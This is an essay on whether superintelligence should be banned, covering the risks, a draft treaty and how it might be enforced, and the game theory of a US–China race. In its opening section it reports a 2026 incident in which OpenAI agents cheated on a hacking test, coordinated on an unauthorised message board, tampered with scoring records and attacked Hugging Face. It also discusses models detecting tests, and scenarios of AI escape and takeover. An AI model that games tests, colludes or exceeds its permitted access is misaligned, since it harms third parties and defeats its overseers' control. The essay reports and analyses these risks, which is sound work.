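Events in July 2026 provided a more direct test of how well companies control their AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days in total at OpenAI and report that, apart from what they note in the text, the company withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

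The agents were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skill. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. About 1,200 of them used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and over several days they worked together to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, partly by trying to tamper with its records. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, from Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF), reproduces these last figures from METR.

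The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such cases and let outsiders investigate the worst. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

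The July incident fits Soares's account of unintended goals quite well. Nobody had asked the agents to work together or to attack another company, but they did both to score well on a test. In 2025 Soares conceded that models that appeared to escape in laboratory experiments might only have been acting out a role. That possibility matters less now that the victim is a real company, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model was acting out a role.

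But the agents were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI was able to stop them. The findings do not show that the agents wanted power or meant to harm people. Their behaviour also cannot establish what a far more capable system would do. Such a system might behave worse, or it might behave better if training methods improve.

Newport blames the incident on OpenAI's negligence. He writes that millions of software developers use similar agents with few problems, but OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them behind weak barriers. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. If he is right, the incident supports strict testing rules at least as well as it supports a ban. Supporters of a ban can reply that OpenAI had every reason to keep its agents contained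 and still failed, and that companies in a race will keep being careless.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI in many ways without having to trust it. Companies can limit a system's access, monitor it, audit it and install automatic cut-offs, much as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. They also expect faults to appear early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, it would soon be sent back to its designers, and no sensible organisation would put it in charge of anything important. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard this as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

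Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on tests being informative. Coxon says that models can now detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour during a test they detect shows little about behaviour at other times. Soares adds that people have not been as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. About ten years earlier, people assured him that only trained gatekeepers would ever talk to an advanced AI and that nobody would let one onto the internet, but companies connected their models as soon as they could. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes six claims, including the claim that control will be enough without alignment.

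Another objection is that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative risk", a danger whose true level might be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations resolved the uncertainty. They hope research will do the same for AI. But some of that research requires building more capable models, which is what supporters of a ban fear, whereas observing an asteroid does not bring it closer.

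### Whether a failure would be final

An uncontrolled AI could kill people without hating them. Soares argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and people need those resources too. Builders destroy ants' nests to put up a skyscraper without hating the ants. A superintelligent system might likewise cover the planet with factories until it was too hot to live on. He thinks people could not predict how it would win, just as someone from 1800 could not predict the tactics of a modern army.

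Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares, objected that society already deals with criminals and terrorists, and that a rogue AI would face police, intelligence agencies and people watching for signs of trouble. Soares agreed that people might recover from some early failures, but he worries about a later point, when an AI could seize control of the world's resources. Developers can learn from their mistakes before that point, but the first system beyond it has to be safe on the first attempt. Earlier tests cannot fully confirm that the safety methods will work then, because every test will have taken place under conditions where people could survive a failure.

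Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, also expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without much better alignment. He is less certain about the result, but says that "most people could die".

Browne treats the same point as a matter of national security. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. A superintelligent system could do all three, so a government that built one would hand control of its most powerful weapon to the weapon itself. He thinks the world has avoided nuclear war partly by luck, even with people in charge of every warhead.

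Newport expects the real harm to be "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Narayanan and Kapoor look for safeguards outside the AI, such as better-protected power grids, banks and laboratories, which would limit what any attacker could do, human or not. This is a strong argument about systems like those of 2026. It is less reassuring about a system that could find weaknesses faster than people could repair them, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone will build one.

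### Why companies do not stop by themselves

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes why AI companies don't stop, even if the people building AI believe that it could kill everyone. Each company thinks that if it stopped, whichever rival worried least about safety would take the lead. A researcher can therefore consider the race reckless and still believe that it is right to take part. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development, which suggests that many of them wanted someone else to change the rules.

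Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought the pressure was partly imaginary, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make an industry dangerous. Steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and clothing manufacturers all cut costs at the expense of safety until regulation penalised them for it. They use self-driving cars to show that competition doesn't always have this effect. Waymo had the best safety record and came out ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and prepared to close.

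These examples show that a government can end a dangerous race without banning the product. But in each of them, regulators knew what safety required. Factory inspectors, for instance, could insist on fire escapes. If Hubinger is right that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, a regulator would not know what to insist on. The fourth premise therefore justifies some kind of law, but it justifies a prohibition only when combined with the second.

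### From danger to prohibition

Even a serious danger may not justify a ban. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger the reasons for it should be. They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

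A ban on superintelligence has the first feature, but it would not have the third if a legislature passed it in the usual way. Whether it has the second depends on the kind of danger. Kapoor and Narayanan write mainly about misuse, where a terrorist does the harm and the developer only made the tool. A company that lost control of its own superintelligence would be directly responsible for the harm, so this part of their objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence than against restrictions on ordinary models.

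People can reject the idea that AI is a normal technology without supporting a ban. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first and still be unlike anything in the past. It concludes that the United States and its allies must keep control of the technology's direction and not slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

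Browne disagrees that anyone could win such a race. He argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would deprive every state of its sovereignty. He therefore wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then assemble a coalition of countries to ban it everywhere. His reasoning is sound as long as governments believe that nobody can control superintelligence. A government that thought its own scientists could control it would see a decisive advantage in building it first.

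### The argument from consent

Supporters also argue that superintelligence would change everyone's life, so its developers should have everyone's permission, which they have not sought. This argument does not depend on any estimate of the risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that his organisation had put the question to the public and that people "think it's unacceptable". Coxon similarly said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

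The evidence for public opposition comes from polls, nearly all of them American, and their questions differ. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% wanted to hold off on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, and 73% favoured robust regulation of AI.

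In a September 2026 Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the Sanders–Casar proposal and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it, a smaller share than among Democrats. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the poll doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

A survey of 2,051 adults later that month partly contradicts these results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States needed to develop it faster than China. A person can want better medical AI and still oppose superintelligence, but the wish to outpace China is harder to combine with a pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a similar mixture in October: 64% said AI was developing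 too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

Many people who support a ban must have reasons other than fear of extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that only 33% of Americans see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, while 65% see a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs and 73% expect it to hack secure computers. This doesn't affect the consent argument, because people may withhold permission for any reason, but it weakens the case of a campaigner who cites the polls as proof that the public accepts the argument about extinction.

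If most Americans came to want superintelligence, the argument from consent would no longer support a ban in the United States, however dangerous the technology still was. American opinion also could not settle the question for the other 95% or so of the world's population, who would live with the consequences too.

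## Could a ban be verified and enforced?

A ban on superintelligence would have to hold in every country, because a single project that escaped it could cause the disaster that the ban's supporters fear. Governments that distrust each other would therefore need ways to check for cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Yudkowsky and Soares, and think the ban might have to last for decades. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

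The United States and China would run the treaty at first, through an Executive Council that could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep records, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Other countries could join the treaty without joining the council.

### Limits on training

The treaty would forbid anyone to train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Models that existed when it took effect could receive at most 10²³ operations of further training. To train a new model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would also have to approve the training in writing. Below 10²² operations, developers could train models without permission. The technical body could make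 exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set it low for a margin of safety, because nobody can test a model before training it.

Other supporters of a ban have chosen very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a compute limit. These limits range from 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ in separate plans by Aguirre and by Miotti and his co-authors. People who share the same fear disagree by a factor of a thousand, so any estimate of the point at which training becomes dangerous is guesswork.

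### Registering the chips

A limit on training is useful only if inspectors know where training could take place. The draft would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. The H100 is a common AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and go on using them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

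Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above that size, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for the technical body's approval. Even broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

The commentary calculates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit and gives a target date for registering clusters of each size.

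| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the very largest clusters, inspectors would register each size at about the time its owners could finish an illegal training run. This schedule is sensible, but it conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty's text. A government that took two years to register its smallest clusters, as projected in the commentary, would miss that deadline by more than a year and a half.

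### Controlling the supply of new chips

Supporters think a ban is feasible largely because so few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips also need. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) suggests that about three factories in the world make all the main processors, but calls this figure speculative.

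Under the draft, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Treaty members could normally buy chips from each other, while countries outside the treaty could expect to be refused, which would give them a reason to join. The council could also cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

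Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of control to keep working for some years, because factories for advanced chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. China is developing its own supply chain, which will make the industry less concentrated. This would be a much bigger problem if China stayed out of the treaty than if it joined and admitted inspectors to its factories.

### Checking what the chips do

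Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are doing, because the same chips can legally run an existing chatbot or illegally train its successor. The draft lists several ways to tell the difference, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use.

One method is for inspectors to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips have to exchange large amounts of data to train a model together, but much less to answer users' questions, so they could still run models but could not train large ones efficiently. Another method is to rerun a small sample of the declared calculations on other machines and check whether the results match. Scher describes research on all these techniques as early-stage, and says better methods of training across slow connections could undermine the limits on data exchange.

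Some newer proposals are designed not to rely on chips that one side might have tampered with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of how a declared cluster was used, but the method is not designed to find undeclared chips.

A ban would need fewer inspectors if chips had built-in controls, but current controls are not secure against a government that owns the chips and can tamper with them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good solutions would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, they wrote that they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise concludes that such controls are feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

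Until these tools are ready, the draft would require inspectors to have continuous access to the chips. If inspectors could not determine what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. This rule limits the danger from poor verification technology, but a facility that could not show that it was complying would have to close, ending any useful services it provided.

The treaty's institutions do not exist either. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start with easier steps, such as tracking their own chips and notifying each other of major training runs. They would then test verification methods together before accepting binding limits.

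### Hidden and scattered chips

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for undeclared chips the weakest part of any such agreement. Koopmanschap had already co-written one of the eight proposals, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

Very large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100s, which needs about 10 megawatts. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them to check.

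Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand H100s could exceed the training limit in 12 days.

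Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A higher training limit would make such a site less useful. 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed the 10²⁷ limit that Miotti and Aguirre prefer. But a higher limit also allows much more powerful models, and supporters don't know whether those would be safe.

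A developer could also spread the work over many small sites. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are, and it forbids research into training methods that would make scattered chips more useful. Enforcing these rules would be much harder than counting chips in a known building.

The risk from hidden stocks of existing chips should be greatest in the treaty's first years. AI chips typically last only a few years, so these stocks would gradually wear out if inspectors controlled new production.

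### Inspections and whistleblowers

The treaty would rely on informants and short-notice inspections to find what satellites and sales records miss. It would protect anyone who reported a secret project in good faith from retaliation, and it would bar the use of confidentiality agreements to silence them. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A large secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and some of them may fear superintelligence.

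Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. If the council approved, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council could approve an inspection only by consensus, which, read literally, would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it.

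Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and by sharing everything the technical body learns with both. A veto would also look suspicious, but without the evidence an inspection might have provided, each government would have to decide what response that suspicion justified.

### Models that people can already download

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights, or internal numbers, of many of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help, and no treaty can recall the copies. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models and restricts only further training.

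This compromise assumes that existing models are not dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues judged this to be true of the models of August 2025, which they thought could do little to help create superintelligence. That judgement is less certain now that leading models write some of their developers' internal code. If running a model could speed up prohibited research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used models as well as how they trained them. The drafters say this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

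They treat the problem as a reason to act quickly. A critic could equally conclude that a treaty, at least in this form, will come too late if it takes years to negotiate.

### When algorithms improve

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Under a fixed limit, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would then be as capable as one that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start, about twelve times the estimated number used to train GPT-4.

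With a sixfold improvement each year, the gain after five years would be 7,776-fold. The same limit would then allow the equivalent of 7.8 × 10²⁷ operations, more than fifteen times the estimate for Grok 4. Developers could fully comply with the treaty and still build models far more capable than those it was meant to prevent.

Neither rate is certain. The threefold figure is an average of past progress, which sometimes came in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, produced a 7.2-fold gain by itself. The sixfold figure assumes faster progress, which might come from AI systems doing more of the research. If efficiency only doubled each year, the five-year gain would be 32-fold. The treaty's ban on research should slow progress, but nobody knows by how much.

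The draft allows the limits to change. The technical body would test newly trained models to learn what a given amount of compute could achieve. Its director-general could tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Lower limits would also be harder to enforce. To offset five years of threefold annual improvement, the council would have to cut the training limit to about 4 × 10²¹, which is low enough to cover some training that the draft currently allows without permission. The cluster limit would have to fall as well. MIRI describes an H100 as 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers. A limit that started at 16 H100s and fell threefold each year would drop to the power of a single home computer in about three and a half to five years. If it fell sixfold each year, that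 would take two to three years.

### Restricting research

To prevent this, the draft restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training on scattered computers, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The technical body would class each activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under supervision. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

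Inspectors would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced models. Inspectors could realistically monitor a group of that size. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a new approach might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers. The drafters admit that the treaty would fail if someone developed a new kind of AI that needed little computing power.

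Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. An inspector can count chips, but cannot easily tell whether a mathematician working on an unrelated problem has found a better training method. Once such a method has spread, nobody can make people forget it. The ban would work best against open, well-funded research, which has produced much of the progress so far.

### Surveillance, censorship and force

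The research restrictions are also the most direct threat to free speech, because they would make it illegal to teach or publish certain ideas. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they propose it reluctantly. They point to American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated some information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. This precedent is legally uncertain, because the government dropped a case against a magazine in 1979 before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated the right to free speech.

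The drafters also accept that a government could abuse centralised data centres and records of researchers' jobs. They suggest narrow powers, openness and international supervision as safeguards, and argue that superintelligence itself carries a greater risk of tyranny. They write that if a company learned to control it, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history.

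That reply is only partly convincing. A government could misuse its new powers immediately, whereas superintelligence may never arrive. The drafters themselves also doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. If they are right, the main alternative to their treaty is extinction, and the comparison with tyranny adds little to their case.

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban would be no more invasive for the average person than controls on nuclear technology, and that governments would not be allowed to build superintelligence either. This answer is reasonable as long as advanced AI depends on rare and expensive chips, because inspectors would have no reason to visit most people, who do not own 16 H100 chips.

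This approach to enforcement would fail if home computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could monitor home computers, and that doing so would not be "morally desirable". They want to censor some research now so that nobody has to monitor everyone's computers later. Someone who values free research highly could reject this proposal, but would need another way to deal with improvements in algorithms.

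A separate objection concerns the military force the treaty would allow. A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a facility was being used to develop superintelligence could sabotage, seize or destroy that facility, even in a country that had never signed the treaty or had left it.

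The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, minimise harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Scher and colleagues argue that states already carry out such attacks, as when the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think explicit rules would deter cheating and make abuse less likely.

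But the council would review an attack only afterwards, and since it decides by consensus, it could not formally condemn the United States or China without that country's agreement. The evidence used to justify an attack might also be wrong. The drafters cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent, but five years later the United States invaded the same country over weapons that turned out not to exist.

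The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. In an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters said they were "not well-versed in international law".

### What imperfect enforcement would achieve

A treaty that missed some cheats could still slow them down considerably, because the clusters that are easiest to hide are also the slowest. At the speeds in the table, 1,000 H100s would need about 16 years to perform the number of operations that Epoch AI estimates it took to train Grok 4, and 10,000 would need about 19 months. A site with 100,000 could do it in two months, so finding the largest sites would slow cheats down the most.

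Much of this delay would disappear if the research ban failed. After five years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms, a developer could match Grok 4 with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 24 days. Hardware controls can delay developers on their own, but not by decades unless algorithmic progress also slows.

Even an imperfectly enforced ban would make illegal projects smaller and more expensive. A secret developer could not openly raise billions from investors, recruit well-known researchers or sell its product to the public. Most researchers would probably prefer a legal job. These obstacles would affect private companies most, because intelligence agencies and armies already have secret budgets and staff who are used to keeping quiet.

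The ban might therefore stop the developers whom outsiders can observe while hidden ones continue. A secret state project would be smaller than today's AI companies, but it might be less careful, because no journalists or independent testers would be there to expose its mistakes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

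## Would rival states agree to a ban?

Many critics think no great power would sign a ban on superintelligence or keep to it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in October 2025 that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" (quoted in the essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*).

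Campaigners want every country to stop, so objections to one country stopping alone don't address their proposal. But rivalry could also undermine a worldwide ban. If a government would gain by building superintelligence while its rivals held back, it would have a reason to cheat or refuse to join.

### Two versions of the race

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, can show when that reason exists. In the table below, two states each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back, and a higher number means a better outcome for that state. The numbers in the middle column are illustrative, and those in the right column come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025).

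| What the states do | If winning is worth having | If superintelligence endangers its maker too |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| Only one builds | 5 for the builder, 0 for the other | 2 for the builder, 0 for the other |
| Both build | 1 each | 1 each |

Suppose that a state would benefit from winning the race to build superintelligence. The United States then does better by building whether China holds back (a payoff of 5 instead of 3) or builds (1 instead of 0). The same is true for China, so both build and get 1, when they could have had 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises are useless here, because each state would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. Inspections could still help if they exposed cheating early enough for the other state to start building too.

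With the numbers on the right, a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by building. It builds only if it expects the rival to build. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 1 + p from building, so it should hold back if p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect inspections could make an agreement work.

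That conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. The numbers also make being the only state without superintelligence worse than joining the race. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it. A government that agreed with them would gain nothing by building it, whatever its rival did.

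Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how beliefs about control affect the decision. American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, and they consider that just as bad as losing control, so they build. An agreement with inspections could change their minds by cutting the chance that China builds one to 5%. New evidence could also change their minds by raising their estimate of the risk of losing control to 30%. But officials who put that risk at 1% would hold back only if they were more than 99% sure of China's restraint, and no inspection method now available could give them that certainty.

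Two people can agree about how trustworthy China is and still disagree about a ban if only one of them thinks American engineers can control superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman add that a race is most dangerous when states have the strongest reason to join it, which is when superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. For one country to gain such an advantage, its AI would probably have to improve very fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. A nuclear-armed rival would also have a reason to attack before the project succeeded. If the project succeeded anyway, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies. This argument is weaker against a government that expects only steady economic gains, because such a government could want to stay ahead without expecting anyone to win decisively.

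### How bad a disaster would have to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how much a state must fear losing control before a pause is in its own interest. Their paper has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, a state should match its rival's pause if

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × Q − 1

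C is the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The paper sets r, the risk that a state that races and wins will cause a catastrophe, at 15%. A higher σ makes the result of the race less predictable. Q is the rival's chance of winning if both states follow the same policy.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), with σ at 0.1, the formula gives a lower threshold of about 1.6, which means both states will race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above that each should pause even if the other races. Cutting the winner's advantage (W) to 0.7 halves the lower threshold to 0.8, so treaties that share the benefits of AI could make restraint easier.

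The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy. The leader should then always match a pause, but the trailing state should do so only if C is at least 3.6. The trailing state has more to gain from a sprint, and because it will probably lose anyway, it runs less risk of causing the catastrophe itself. This supports the critics' worry that China would keep going if the United States stopped.

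The model also has a serious limitation as an argument for a ban, because a state that pauses in the model can still win the race, with no risk of catastrophe. The "pause" is therefore slow and perfectly safe development, which resembles a conditional ban that scientists eventually lift. The model is not evidence that states would accept a permanent ban, under which no state could ever win.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' fear of losing control is rising, and cite the AI safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024 as evidence. More recent events suggest otherwise. Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) that the Paris summit of February 2025 dropped "safety" from its name and at times resembled a trade fair. Donald Trump also began his second term by rolling back Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

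### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American policy in late 2026 fits the prisoner's dilemma. In September, President Trump promised at the United Nations to encourage superintelligence. He also said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

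The incoming Democratic Congress cannot easily change this. It could pass a domestic ban, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. The president would have to negotiate any treaty, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States is therefore unlikely to join a worldwide ban before his term ends in January 2029.

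Chinese officials speak more readily about risk. When President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for cooperation to guard against the dangers of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that in May a foreign ministry spokesperson had said the two countries should work together on the "development and governance" of AI. Neither statement proposes prohibiting any kind of AI.

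The two governments first announced a dialogue on AI that same month, after a summit in Beijing. After another summit, in Washington in September, they said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the two sides are not necessarily negotiating about superintelligence as campaigners define it.

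An agreement to talk is a small commitment. The White House gave no start date for the incident channel, and nobody has specified which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The China analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

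Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But the new agreement restricts how armies use AI, so a government could honour it and still build superintelligence. The evidence for it is Bessent's account in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

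The talks could still matter if the two countries face a trust dilemma, because each would then need evidence that the other takes the danger seriously. If officials on both sides think they can control superintelligence, better communication will not stop them from racing to build it.

### Starting without the great powers

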